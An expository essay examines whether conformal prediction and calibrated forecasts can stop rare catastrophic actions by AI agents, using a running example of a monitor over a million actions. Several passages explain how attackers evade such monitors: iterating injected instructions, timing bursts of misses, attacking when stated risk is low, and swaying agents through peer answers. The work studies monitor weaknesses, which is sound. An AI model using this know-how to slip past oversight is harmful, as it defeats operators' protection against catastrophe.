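# Can long-run average coverage guarantees protect against rare catastrophic AI failures?

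## Prediction sets, AI monitors and the meaning of a miss

Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that put a margin of error around a predictive model's output. The user picks a target miss rate, α, and for each new case the method returns a prediction set, which contains the answers it counts as possibly true. The true answer should fall outside the set in no more than a fraction α of cases. Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and their collaborators developed the approach from the late 1990s on. It has spread through machine learning because it requires little of the underlying model, which may be badly wrong or a black box. Some later methods keep the long-run share of misses near α on any sequence of data, even one that an adversary picks.

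Researchers now propose these methods for supervising AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to do things like run commands or make payments. Suppose a monitor reviews 1,000,000 of an agent's actions and blocks the ones it scores as dangerous. Its operator accepts a miss rate of 0.1% of all actions, so up to 1,000 harmful actions can go through. If ten of the million actions would be catastrophic, the monitor could let through all ten, along with 990 less harmful ones, and still meet its target. This raises the question of whether a guarantee about the average miss rate gives any protection against catastrophic actions.

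The scale of the example is realistic. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used automated classification on a random sample of 998,481 actions by agents built on the company's models, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, or roughly 8,000 in a million. Most of those would not be disasters, since even an email to a customer is irreversible. A catastrophe is a failure so harmful or irreversible that one occurrence is unacceptable. A severity scale in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) suggests where that threshold might be in software work. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and company-wide irreversible harm, such as leaking a firm's entire source code, scores 10. Where harm becomes unacceptable depends on who bears the loss, and statistical methods cannot determine it.

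### Split conformal prediction on nine cases

The simplest version of the method is split conformal prediction, which Harris Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2002. It needs a trained model and a calibration set, which consists of past cases with known answers that the model was not trained on. It also needs a score, a number that is higher when an answer fits the model's prediction less well.

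Take a model that predicts how many minutes a job will last, and let the score be the gap between prediction and outcome. On nine past jobs the gaps, sorted, were 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 11, 14 and 30 minutes. The user accepts a miss rate of 20%. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. Compute the position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where n is the number of calibration cases. Here that is 0.8 × 10 = 8.
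2. Take the score in that position as the threshold. The eighth smallest gap is 14 minutes.
3. For a new job, put into the prediction set every answer whose score is at most the threshold. If the model predicts 40 minutes, the set runs from 26 to 54.

If nothing distinguishes the new job from the nine old ones, its unknown gap is equally likely to hold any rank among the ten, from smallest to largest. The true duration falls outside the set only when the new gap exceeds 14 minutes, which means that it ranks ninth or tenth. The chance of that is 2 in 10, so the set should cover the truth 80% of the time. This doesn't depend on the quality of the model. A poor model has large gaps, and therefore a high threshold and wide sets, but the new gap is still equally likely to hold any rank.

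The condition that nothing distinguishes the new case is called exchangeability. Data are exchangeable if every ordering of them is equally probable, so their order carries no information. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable, and so are cards dealt from a shuffled deck, even though the cards are not independent. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) prove in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that if the data are exchangeable, the method has marginal coverage, meaning that the prediction set contains the truth with probability at least 1 − α. If no two scores tie, the probability exceeds 1 − α by at most 1/(n + 1).

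"Marginal" means averaged over everything that could vary, including which cases landed in the calibration set and which kind of case comes next. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a doctor whose forecasts are right for 95% of patients overall but for none under 25. Ruling this out would require conditional coverage, which is a separate guarantee for each kind of case.

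Small targets also require a lot of data. With nine calibration cases and α = 5%, the required position is 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, which rounds up to 10, but there are only nine scores. By convention, the threshold then becomes infinite and the method returns the full set, which is never wrong but is uninformative because it contains every possible answer. At the running example's target of 0.1%, the method always returns the full set if there are fewer than 999 calibration cases.

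An operator usually calibrates once and keeps the resulting threshold, so even with 999 cases, whether the true miss rate is above or below the target depends a good deal on luck. For independent cases without ties, Angelopoulos and colleagues give the exact distribution of that rate. With 999 cases and a 0.1% target, it averages 0.1% but has a 13.5% chance of exceeding 0.2%. An operator who wants 95% confidence that the rate is at or below the target needs more cases. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) applies the formula m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α) to agent monitors, where m is the number of independent cases, α is the target miss rate and δ is the accepted chance that the true rate exceeds it. With δ = 5%, the formula requires 59 cases for α = 5% and 2,995 for α = 0.1%.

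### From prediction sets to blocked actions

A monitor uses a danger score for each action the agent proposes, instead of the gap in minutes. If the score is at or below a threshold, the system runs the action. Otherwise it takes a fallback action that is assumed to be safe and always available, such as stopping or asking a human.

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor of this kind for agents that operate phone apps. It uses a calibration set of n actions labelled harmful or harmless. For each candidate threshold, it counts the harmful actions that would have run, adds one, and divides by n + 1. The monitor then uses the highest threshold for which the result is at most the target α. Adding one allows for the worst case, in which the next action is harmful and runs. With 999 labelled actions, a target of 1% allows up to nine harmful actions to run, and a target of 0.1%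 allows none. If the actions are exchangeable, the expected share of all proposed actions that are both harmful and executed is at most α.

The procedure looks for the most permissive threshold that fits the budget, so it can allow more harm than a fixed threshold would. On a test set with a budget of 5%, Feng and colleagues compared fixed thresholds between 0.5 and 0.9 with the calibrated one, which was 0.952. Harm got through on 0.56% to 1.86% of steps with the fixed thresholds and on 2.42% with the calibrated one. The agent also ran slightly more actions with the calibrated threshold, 89.95% against at most 89.02%. Calibration made the agent more autonomous and somewhat less safe than an arbitrary cautious setting would have. This is reasonable if 5% really is tolerable, but when the harm would be catastrophic, an unused budget doesn't justify a looser threshold.

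### Two meanings of a miss

Moving from prediction sets to monitors changes what counts as an error. A prediction set for an action's label is wrong when it leaves out the true label, whether that is "harmful" or "harmless", and label coverage counts both kinds of error. For a monitor that controls harm, false alarms don't count as errors, only harmful actions that it lets through.

The denominator is a second source of ambiguity. Feng and colleagues bound harmful executed actions as a share of all proposed actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the monitor in the company's coding agent, reports misses as a share of dangerous actions. The monitor let through 17% of 52 real dangerous actions collected from employees' sessions (its false-negative rate) and blocked 0.4% of harmless actions (its false-positive rate).

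Suppose that 100 of the million actions are harmful, including the ten catastrophic ones. The table compares a monitor that has those two error rates with one that labels every action harmless.

| What is counted | Monitor with Anthropic's error rates | Monitor that blocks nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels of either kind, as a share of all actions | 0.40% (about 4,017) | 0.01% (100) |
| Harmful actions let through, as a share of all actions | 0.0017% (17) | 0.01% (100) |
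| Harmful actions let through, as a share of harmful actions | 17% (17) | 100% (100) |

The idle monitor meets a 0.1% target on label coverage, while the working monitor fails it because of its false alarms. Both easily meet the target on harm as a share of all actions, though the working monitor does better. Both fail it on the last measure. The idle monitor passes on the first two measures only because harm is rare. Whenever fewer than 0.1% of actions are harmful, a monitor can keep harm below 0.1% of all actions by doing nothing.

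The target can be set on the last measure instead, but then only harmful actions can serve as calibration cases, and there are few of them. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theory of safety monitors for tool-using agents, notes that with n labelled violations, a certified monitor has to block everything once its target falls below about 1/(n + 1). With 52 dangerous actions, that floor is 1.9%. Lowering it to 0.1% would take 999 dangerous actions, an unacceptable number to collect if they have to be real catastrophes.

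The unit also matters, since an operator may care more about whole tasks than single actions. Gao calculates that a monitor that wrongly flags 5% of actions will wrongly flag at least one action in 40.1% of ten-action tasks, if the errors are independent. Misses accumulate likewise, so at a miss rate of 0.1% per action, a task of 100 actions has a 9.5% chance of containing at least one miss.

In the running example, then, a miss is a harmful action let through, and the 0.1% is a share of all 1,000,000 actions.

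### Why deployed agents are not exchangeable

Everything so far depends on new cases resembling the old ones. For deployed agents they often don't, most obviously because the users and their work change. Anthropic reported that the user base of its coding agent doubled between January and mid-February 2026, and that the longest stretches of unsupervised work had nearly doubled in the three months to January. A threshold fitted in the autumn would have been applied to a different population by spring.

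A change of tasks can be enough to break a guarantee. Gao tested monitors that predict whether an agent will carry out malicious instructions planted in its tool results. He used 100 calibration cases to set thresholds for a false-alarm rate of at most 10%, but on new tasks the rates were 18.7% to 20.0%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, a rate of 18.7% or higher would have had a probability of about 0.2%. False alarms mostly waste time, but the same kind of mismatch could also push a monitor's miss rate above its limit.

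Coverage can also fail completely. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) calibrated prediction sets for network-traffic classifiers on one dataset, with a target miss rate of 10%, and tested them on another. Two of the classifiers still gave the right answer 77–78% of the time, but their prediction sets never contained it. The classifiers had been very confident on the first dataset, so the threshold was set where only very confident answers could meet it, and almost none did on the second dataset. The sets were empty on 96–100% of inputs, so an operator could notice the failure without knowing any true answers.

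Coverage can also fail when a model is updated. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Continuous AI Agent Evaluation* (2026) tracked forecasts of agents' performance scores and found that fixed-width intervals lost coverage after a new version of the coding agent Windsurf came out. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that agents' actions alter the environment in which they act next, so agents also change their own data.

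Adversaries are the hardest case. Someone who plants instructions in a web page can keep rewriting them until one version gets past the monitor, so the attacks that arrive are not a random draw from the attacks in the calibration set. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) tests a subtler attack, in which language models calibrated while answering alone then read other agents' answers, some of them controlled by an attacker. This changed the models' scores even though the questions stayed the same. On items where the largest single model tested had flipped its answer, a safeguard that chooses between acting and escalating to a human acted on the attacker's answer 71% of the time.

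Some shifts can be corrected. If the mix of apps on users' phones changes, Feng and colleagues can reweight their calibration cases by how common each app has become. Reweighting requires knowing what changed and having old cases that resemble the new ones. Reweighting does not help when the scores shift while the inputs stay the same, or when an opponent chooses the inputs in response to the monitor.

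A guarantee for such conditions cannot assume exchangeability. Adaptive conformal inference (ACI), which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021, widens its prediction sets after a miss and narrows them after a success. It limits the actual share of misses over a long run for any sequence of cases, but gives no probability guarantee for the next case.

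## What adaptive conformal prediction guarantees on any sequence of data

To build ACI, Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replaced the fixed α of split conformal prediction with a working level that responds to errors. Write α(t) for the level at round t, and let err(t) be 1 if round t was a miss and 0 if it was not. After each round the method sets

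α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t)),

where the step size γ is a small positive number that the user chooses. A miss lowers the level by γ(1 − α), which raises the threshold and widens the next set. A success raises the level by γα, and the next set becomes slightly narrower. With a 10% target and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the level by 0.0045 and a success raises it by 0.0005, so nine successes cancel one miss.

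The level can fall below 0 or rise above 1, and the guarantee depends on how the method handles these cases. Below 0, it returns the full set of possible answers, which cannot miss, and above 1, it returns the empty set, which always misses.

### Why the misses must average out

The proof first shows that the level stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Each update moves the level by less than γ, so it could fall below −γ only by dropping again when it was already below 0. But when the level is below 0, the prediction set contains every possible outcome, so the round is a success and the level rises. Similarly, when the level is above 1, the set is empty, so the round is a miss and the level falls.

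Now add up all the updates from round 1 to round T. Every intermediate level appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last remain (mathematicians call this a telescoping sum). What is left is

number of misses = αT + (α(1) − α(T+1))/γ.

Both levels on the right lie in a fixed interval, so the number of misses can differ from αT only by a fixed amount, however long the stream becomes. Dividing by T gives the bound of Gibbs and Candès:

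|misses/T − α| ≤ (max{α(1), 1 − α(1)} + γ)/(Tγ).

The argument doesn't use probability, so the bound holds even if the model is bad, the operator refits the scores every day, or an adversary who knows the method's settings picks each case to cause trouble. The bound requires a starting level between 0 and 1, a full set that is always available, and feedback after every round on whether the set missed.

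Feedback is the hardest of these to arrange. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) adapts the proof to delayed outcomes by splitting the stream into interleaved subsequences, each with its own level and telescoping sum. The bound still holds, but each subsequence adds slack. An undiscovered miss is a worse problem than a late one, because the update treats it as a success and the guarantee covers only recorded misses.

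### A million actions at a target of 0.1%

In the running example, α = α(1) = 0.001 and T = 1,000,000. We use γ = 0.005, the step size in Gibbs and Candès's experiments, and assume for now that the method predicts a label for each action. The bound is then (0.999 + 0.005)/5,000, or about 0.0002, so the realised miss rate must lie between 0.08% and 0.12%, or 800 to 1,200 misses.

The exact formula for the number of misses gives a tighter upper limit. The final level cannot be below −0.005, so there can be at most 1,000 + 0.006/0.005 misses, which rounds down to 1,001. A total near 1,200 would require a starting level near 1. The method would then begin with almost empty sets and could miss about 200 times in a row before it had widened them. Gibbs and Candès consider their bound approximately tight for this early period.

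Starting at 0.001 prevents an early burst of misses, but a later one is still possible. If the first 199,800 actions are easy and produce no misses, the level climbs from 0.001 to 1, because each success adds 0.000005. An adversary can then cause 201 misses in a row before the level falls below 0 and the sets become full. At the end of the burst, the running miss rate is 0.1005%, almost exactly on target.

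The lower limit of 800 is just as binding. If the model is perfect and every action is easy, the level still reaches 1 after 199,800 rounds. The method then starts returning empty sets, about one in every 1,000 rounds, and by the end it has made 801 avoidable errors. *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (Srinivas, 2025) explains that researchers accept a two-sided target because a method that is not allowed to cover too often has to leave some answers out, so coverage serves as a stand-in for small sets. That is sensible for forecasting, but deliberate errors on easy data have no obvious benefit in a safety application.

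In the simulations of *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (2026), a one-sided alternative kept the running average miss rate below α in every replication, but it sometimes abstained and its sets were wider.

A monitor that controls harm behaves differently, because only harmful actions let through count as misses. Blocking everything still prevents misses, so the upper limit of 1,001 remains. But letting everything through causes no misses while the stream is harmless, so the level keeps climbing past 1 if the operator applies the update unchanged. After 500,000 harmless actions, it is about 2.5. If a run of harmful actions follows, the monitor lets through the first 301, however dangerous it scores them. All ten catastrophic actions in the example could be among those 301.

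The step size determines both how long such bursts can last and how often the method has to output full sets. With γ = 0.005, one miss at level 0.001 lowers the level to about −0.004, and the method then outputs 799 full sets before the level returns to 0. If the data are independent and the miss rate at each level equals that level, a little under half of all the sets in the example are full. A monitor would then block or escalate nearly half of all actions.

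Smaller steps avoid this but allow longer bursts of misses. With γ = 0.0001, a miss barely moves the level, so no long run of full sets follows it. But if the first 999,000 actions are easy, the level rises to about 0.1, and an adversary can then make every one of the last 1,000 actions a miss while keeping the total at the intended 1,000.

Simulations show the drawback of large steps on ordinary data. Zaffran, Féron and colleagues, in *Adaptive Conformal Predictions for Time Series* (2022), ran ACI on artificial time series with γ = 0.01 and γ = 0.05, and found orders of magnitude more infinite intervals with the larger step. In one series, the larger step gave 562 points an infinite interval. The smaller step's finite intervals missed only 53 of those points. Most of the other infinite intervals were overreactions to earlier misses on easy points.

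### A schedule that ignores the data

An operator can hit a target miss rate without looking at the data, by returning a mix of full and empty sets. In the running example, these could be 999,000 full sets followed by 1,000 empty ones. Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues describe such a schedule in *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023), using intervals of maximum and minimum width, and call it "trivial". They add that alternating the two kinds of set makes the coverage bound hold at every moment. If every thousandth set is empty, the number of misses is always within one of the target. ACI's count can fall 200 short of the target, so the schedule that ignores the data does better on long-run coverage alone.

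Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, prove a general version. For any target miss rate α up to 50%, some method returns only full and empty sets and still has long-run coverage of exactly 1 − α. They attribute the problem to averaging coverage over rounds before measuring the gap to the target, which lets too much coverage at one time offset too little at another. They propose measuring the gap in each round and then adding up the sizes of the gaps, a total they call regret. In the blind schedule, coverage is 0.1 percentage points too high in 999,000 rounds and 99.9 points too low in the other 1,000. Its regret is 1,998 and grows in proportion to the length of the stream. If a method's regret grows more slowly than the stream, its long-run coverage must approach the target, but good long-run coverage does not imply low regret.

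Nobody would deploy the blind schedule, but working methods can come to resemble it. In *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms*, Liu, Dobriban and Orabona (2026) call coverage alone "a meaningless metric" and compare several methods on ten years of American Express share prices, with a target miss rate of 5%. A version of ACI that tunes its own step size covered 95.6% of the days, but its interval was infinite on at least a tenth of them. Another method, based on betting strategies, avoided that problem and covered 92.0%, but at one point it missed on 15 days in a row. An operator who saw only the coverage figures would have noticed neither problem.

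Some extra width is unavoidable for any method with a guarantee on arbitrary data. Srinivas compares the average width of a method's intervals with that of the best fixed interval, which one can pick only after seeing the whole sequence. Suppose the target miss rate is 50% and the outcomes in the first half of the sequence are spread between 0 and 0.01. In the second half, their range either expands to 0 to 1 or shrinks to 0 to 0.0001. The best fixed interval needs to cover only the narrower half, so its width is at most 0.01 in the first case and 0.0001 in the second.

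A method cannot tell the two streams apart until halfway through. If it covers many of the early outcomes and the stream then shrinks, it has used intervals far wider than 0.0001. If it leaves them uncovered and the stream expands, it has to make up the coverage on outcomes spread over the whole range. In one of the two cases its average width is many times the optimum, and the ratio grows without limit as the early range gets smaller. Srinivas uses related constructions to prove that any method whose coverage approaches 1 − α on arbitrary sequences must use very wide sets in the worst case. Srinivas also gives an algorithm that keeps its intervals within a constant factor of the best width by allowing more misses, which can exceed αT by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the range of possible widths.

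### What the stock-market experiment measured

Worst cases may be rare in practice, so ACI's performance on real data matters too. Gibbs and Candès tested it on the volatility of 12 stocks, predicting the squared return from one day's opening price to the next. They made each day's prediction with GARCH(1,1), a standard model of changing volatility, using the previous 1,250 trading days. The score was the prediction's relative error, and the target miss rate was 10%. They ran both ACI and a version with a fixed level, and computed the coverage of each in moving windows of 500 trading days, or about two years.

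The fixed version's coverage strayed far from 90% on the four stocks in the main text. One of them was the mortgage company Fannie Mae, whose volatility it failed to cover during the 2008 financial crisis. ACI's coverage stayed within the range expected if each day had an independent 10% chance of a miss. Gibbs and Candès picked these four stocks because the fixed version clearly failed on them, so these results overstate how much adapting helps on a typical stock. They report that ACI performed well on all 12 stocks they tested.

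This result is better than the theorem guarantees. In any 500-day window, the telescoping sum only keeps the number of misses within 202 of the expected 50, so coverage could have dropped to about 50% without contradicting the proof. The good local coverage therefore depended on these stocks and this score. Coverage swung much more widely when the score used absolute error instead of relative error, although the long-run guarantee was the same.

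The experiment also measured how often the intervals missed, not how large the missed moves were. Suppose the upper end of an interval corresponds to a price change of 2%. A change of 2.1% and a crash of 20% each count as one miss and lower the level by the same 0.0045, even though the crash's squared return is a hundred times the upper limit. An investor who had borrowed heavily might survive many changes of 2.1% but be ruined by a single 20% crash.

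The same design also could not test a target miss rate of 0.1%. A 500-day window would contain only 0.5 misses on average. A window would need 50,000 cases to average 50 misses, the number expected in the original experiment.

### Step sizes that shrink

Constant steps also cause problems even when the data are independent draws from one source. Angelopoulos and colleagues analyse a close relative of ACI that adjusts the threshold directly, raising it after a miss and lowering it after a success. They show that, with a constant step on such data, the probability that the next set contains the truth comes arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1 infinitely often.

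Shrinking the steps over time fixes this. The coverage probability converges to 1 − α if the steps shrink fast enough, but not so fast that the threshold gets stuck, and if the scoring functions also converge. Steps proportional to t^(−0.6) shrink at a suitable rate.

A weaker guarantee still holds for arbitrary sequences. If all scores lie between 0 and B and the step at round t is η(t), the miss rate after T rounds is within (B + η(1))/(η(T)T) of the target. The proof resembles the earlier one. The threshold stays in a bounded range, so the sum of the errors, each weighted by its step size, is bounded over any stretch of the stream. Removing the weights multiplies the bound by up to 1/η(T).

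The weaker form guarantees much less when the target miss rate is small. With scores between 0 and 1 and η(t) = t^(−0.6), the bound on the gap between the actual and target miss rates after a million rounds is about 0.8 percentage points, or 8,000 misses. If the target is 1,000 misses, the theorem excludes only totals above about 9,000. By then the steps have shrunk to 0.00025, so a threshold at the bottom of its range when an attack begins takes about 4,000 misses to reach the top.

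### The price of a tight average

An operator thus has to choose between a tight guarantee on arbitrary data and steady behaviour on ordinary data. In *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) work out how much of this conflict is unavoidable. They require a method's miss rate to stay within κT^(−β) of α at every time T and on every sequence, where κ is a constant and β lies between 0 and 1. The number of misses may therefore differ from αT by at most κT^(1−β). This limit is constant when β = 1, as in ACI with constant steps, and grows like √T when β = 1/2.

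They then ask how well such a method can do when the data are independent draws from one source. They compare it with an oracle that knows the source and whose sets miss the true answer with probability exactly α in every round. The measure of difference is the expected number of rounds in which the true answer lies in only one of the two sets, the method's or the oracle's. This number is at least the sum, over all rounds, of the gap between the method's actual miss probability and α.

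The lowest achievable loss is of order T^max(1/2, β). One of the two difficulties behind this rate is that a method has to learn the right threshold from past data. Its error after t rounds is of order 1/√t, which adds up to order √T over the whole stream. No method can avoid this, with or without a constraint on long-run coverage.

The other difficulty is that even the oracle's misses are random. Over a million independent rounds with a miss probability of 0.1%, the number of misses has a standard deviation of about 32, so a total of 950 or 1,050 would be unremarkable. To keep the total within one or two of 1,000, a method must repeatedly override a good set, using a full one when misses have run high and an empty one when they have run low. A random count confined to a band of width W touches the edge in a share of rounds of order 1/W. Here the width is of order T^(1−β), which gives about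 T^β overrides. When β is below 1/2, the band is wider than the natural variation and overrides are rare. When β is above 1/2, overrides account for most of the inefficiency. This change is the "phase transition" in the paper's subtitle.

Gui and colleagues also give a method that achieves the best possible rate. It runs split conformal prediction on all past data and intervenes only when the next outcome could push the count outside its band. ACI with shrinking steps satisfies the same constraints at a higher cost, of order T^((1+β)/2), because its threshold moves after every observation. In simulations with a 10% target and 250,000 rounds, ACI's cost grew faster than the intervening method's for all three values of β tested.

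The table shows how much each quantity grows when a stream becomes 100 times longer. It leaves out constant factors, which depend on α and κ.

| β | Permitted deviation in the number of misses | Lowest achievable cost | Cost of ACI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25 times | 10 times | 20 times |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 10 times | 32 times |
| 0.7 | 4 times | 25 times | 50 times |
| 1 (constant steps) | no growth | 100 times | 100 times |

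### Coverage at a given moment

The average error in a single round is the total error divided by the number of rounds, T. With β at or below 1/2, the best method's average error shrinks at a rate of 1/√T, so on independent data its coverage approaches the target. With β = 1, the tightest long-run guarantee, the average error does not shrink. This guarantee therefore rules out steady coverage, even on data where plain split conformal prediction would achieve it.

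In the running example with independent data, ACI's miss probability is zero for a little under half of the actions, because the prediction set is full. For the rest, it averages about 0.18%, nearly twice the target. The long-run rate of 0.1% is the average over both groups, so an operator who wants to know the risk of the current action has to look up the current level.

Gibbs and Candès prove a result about the miss probability at a single moment, but it requires extra assumptions. The data must come from an environment that switches between states at random in a stable way, and the method must have run long enough to settle. The typical gap between the miss probability and α depends on how fast the environment changes and on the step size γ. If the environment never changes, the score estimates are ideal and γ is 0.005, their bound allows a typical gap of 5 percentage points. That gap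 may be tolerable for a target miss rate of 10%, but it is 50 times a target of 0.1%.

Liang and colleagues assume that the data are independent but that their source may change. Their method checks for drift and recalibrates when it detects any. If the source changes abruptly N times over T rounds, the method's total regret is of order √((N + 1)T), up to logarithmic factors. They prove that no method that sets its threshold from past scores can improve on this rate. With nine changes in a million rounds, the formula gives an average gap of about 0.3 percentage points before constants and logarithms. This guarantee covers typical moments, but the gap is about three times a 0.1% target. The guarantee also does not extend to an attacker who reacts to the monitor's past behavior.

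For arbitrary data, no prediction set that leaves out a possible answer can come with a coverage guarantee for the next case, because an adversary who sees the set can make an omitted answer the true one. Srinivas notes that a predictor with such a guarantee would essentially have to return every possible answer every time, which for a monitor means never letting the agent act.

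## What calibrated probability forecasts guarantee on any sequence of data

A monitor can output the probability that an action is harmful, instead of a set of possible answers, and leave the operator to decide which risks to accept. The usual test of such probabilities is calibration, meaning that they match observed frequencies. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, defines calibration by grouping days with the same forecast. It should rain on about 30% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain.

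For each stated probability p, let n(p) be the number of rounds with that forecast and m(p) the number of those rounds in which the event occurs. If the forecasts are right, m(p) should be close to p × n(p). The cumulative calibration error adds up the gaps over every p the forecaster has used:

calibration error = Σ |m(p) − p × n(p)|.

Suppose a forecaster says 10% on 50 days and 60% on another 50, and it rains on 9 days in the first group and 27 in the second. The forecasts implied 5 and 30 rainy days, so the gaps are 4 and 3. The cumulative error is therefore 7, or an average of 0.07 over the 100 days. Comparing only the totals, 36 rainy days against an implied 35, would have shown an error of only 1.

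Long-run coverage, which Dawid describes as a parallel idea, checks the overall success rate, because every round has the same stated probability and so belongs to one group. A conformal method can also widen its set until success is certain, whereas a forecaster can change only the probability it gives to a fixed event. ACI can therefore meet its coverage target without randomising, but a forecaster must randomise to guarantee calibration.

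### Why forecasters have to randomise

Dawid proved that a coherent Bayesian, who derives every forecast from one initial probability distribution, must be certain of being well calibrated in the long run. He doubted that any such distribution would be calibrated on every possible sequence, and Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that none is. In his proof, whenever the forecast is x, rain occurs with a different probability, f(x). The days with a forecast of x then have a rain frequency of f(x), so the forecaster is miscalibrated at every value used repeatedly.

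The argument applies to any deterministic forecaster, Bayesian or not. *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) gives a version in which it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%. Every forecast is then wrong by at least 50 percentage points, always in the same direction for a given forecast, so the cumulative error is at least T/2 after T rounds. An attacker who can run a copy of a deterministic monitor could do the same by attacking only when the stated risk is low.

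*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) showed that randomising defeats this strategy. The forecaster draws each forecast from a probability distribution. The adversary may know that distribution and the whole history, but must choose the outcome without seeing the draw. Under these rules, a forecaster can make the average calibration error as small as desired on any sequence. Several journals rejected the paper because it "cannot be true", according to *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022).

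Hart's proof treats forecasting as a game against a "rainmaker". It first assumes that the forecaster knows the rainmaker's strategy and therefore the chance of rain each day. The forecaster can then announce this chance, rounded to the nearest of N evenly spaced values. Rounding adds at most 1/(2N) to the average error, and over T days random variation in the weather adds at most ½√(N/T) in expectation. After N³ days each part is at most 1/(2N), so the expected average error is at most 1/N.

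This shows that the forecaster has a good reply to each strategy the rainmaker might use. Von Neumann's minimax theorem applies to finite games where both players can randomise. If every strategy of one player has a reply that achieves a certain result, the other player has a single randomised strategy that achieves that result against all of them. The forecaster therefore doesn't need to know anything about the rainmaker.

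The proof shows that a method exists without constructing one, but Foster and Hart give a simple procedure. For each forecast on a grid, the procedure tracks the gap between the number of rainy days that followed it and the number it implied. If some forecast has a gap of zero, the procedure announces that forecast. Otherwise, there are always two neighbouring forecasts where the lower was followed by too much rain and the higher by too little. The procedure picks one of these two at random, with probabilities inversely proportional to the sizes of their gaps.

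Suppose that days with a 30% forecast have included four more rainy days than predicted, and days with a 40% forecast two fewer. The procedure announces 30% with probability 1/3 and 40% with probability 2/3. Rain would widen the gap if the forecast was 30% and narrow it if the forecast was 40%, and a dry day would do the reverse. The sum of the squared gaps therefore rises in expectation by only 0.67 if it rains and 0.40 if it stays dry, whereas announcing 30% with certainty would raise it by 6.09 on a rainy day. With this kind of random choice, a fine enough grid of forecasts makes the long-run average error as small as the forecaster likes.

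The procedure uses no information about clouds or air pressure. Foster and Hart suggest that "backcasting" would be a better name, since the method only balances past errors. In *The Unholy Methods of Soothsayers*, Recht (2026) treats such methods as mathematical proof that one can predict well without understanding the world. A monitor could likewise be calibrated on every data stream without any information about what makes an action dangerous.

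### How small the error can be

The running example has a million rounds, or 100³, so N can be 100 in Hart's bound. The expected average error is then at most one percentage point, and the expected cumulative error is at most 10,000, ten times the number of misses the operator accepts. Over T rounds, the bound on the cumulative error is of order T^(2/3), the rate that Foster and Vohra first obtained.

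Nobody improved this exponent for over two decades, until Dagan, Golowich and colleagues (2024) did so in *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration*. They related forecasting to a game on a row of cells, which correspond to ranges of probability. One player points to an empty cell, and the other puts a plus or a minus in it. A plus stands for an uncorrected error from forecasts that were too low, and a minus for one from forecasts that were too high.

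When the chance of the event later falls below the value of a cell marked with a plus, the forecaster can announce that value again. The new forecast is too high, which offsets the old error. The second player may therefore erase pluses to the right of the chosen cell and, by the same reasoning in reverse, minuses to its left. Dagan and colleagues found a strategy that keeps the number of remaining signs well below the number of cells, which implies a calibration error that grows more slowly than T^(2/3).

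Their proof didn't specify the new exponent. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) simplified the strategy and obtained an upper bound of order T^0.662942288, the best explicit rate known. These proofs show that a forecaster exists but don't give an efficient algorithm. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (Zhang, 2026) gave the first efficient algorithm with an exponent below 2/3.

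The best lower bound, also from Dagan and colleagues, is of order T^0.54389. It holds even if the adversary fixes the whole sequence before seeing any forecasts. Ignoring constant factors, the upper bound for a million rounds is about 9,500 and the lower bound is about 1,800, and the true rate lies between them.

Part of the difficulty is that calibration error puts nearly equal forecasts in separate groups. If half of all days are rainy, a constant forecast of 50% has no error. But if the forecaster adds a different tiny amount each day, every day forms its own group and the cumulative error over T days is about T/2. Smooth calibration error avoids this by letting errors at nearby forecasts offset each other. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (Ji and Gu, 2026) proves that the best achievable growth rate for smooth error is √T. Its adversary makes the event more likely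 after it has occurred more often than forecast, and less likely after the opposite, which makes past errors harder to correct. This forces an expected error of at least 9√T/155, or 58 in a million rounds. The same bound applies to ordinary calibration error, which is never smaller than smooth error.

A related measure, calibration distance, is the total amount by which the forecasts would have to change to be perfectly calibrated. Ji and Gu cite a deterministic algorithm that keeps it to at most 2√T + 1 over T rounds on every sequence. Oakes's argument doesn't apply, because small changes to a forecast no longer move it into a separate group. Foster and Hart point out that the guarantees of such methods hold even if the adversary sees each forecast before acting. For a million rounds the limit is 2,001, an average change of 0.2 percentage points per forecast. That is a small error for a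 forecast of 30%, but it is 200 times the 0.001% base rate of catastrophic actions in the running example.

### Calibration when the event is rare

Suppose an event occurs 3 times in 1,000,000 rounds and a forecaster predicts zero risk every time. All the forecasts fall into one group, with n(0) = 1,000,000 and m(0) = 3, so the cumulative error is 3 and the average error is 3 in a million. By this measure the forecaster is excellent, and its cumulative error is less than 1/3,000 of Hart's bound. In the running example, the same forecaster would have a cumulative error of 10 and would give no warning of any of the ten catastrophic actions.

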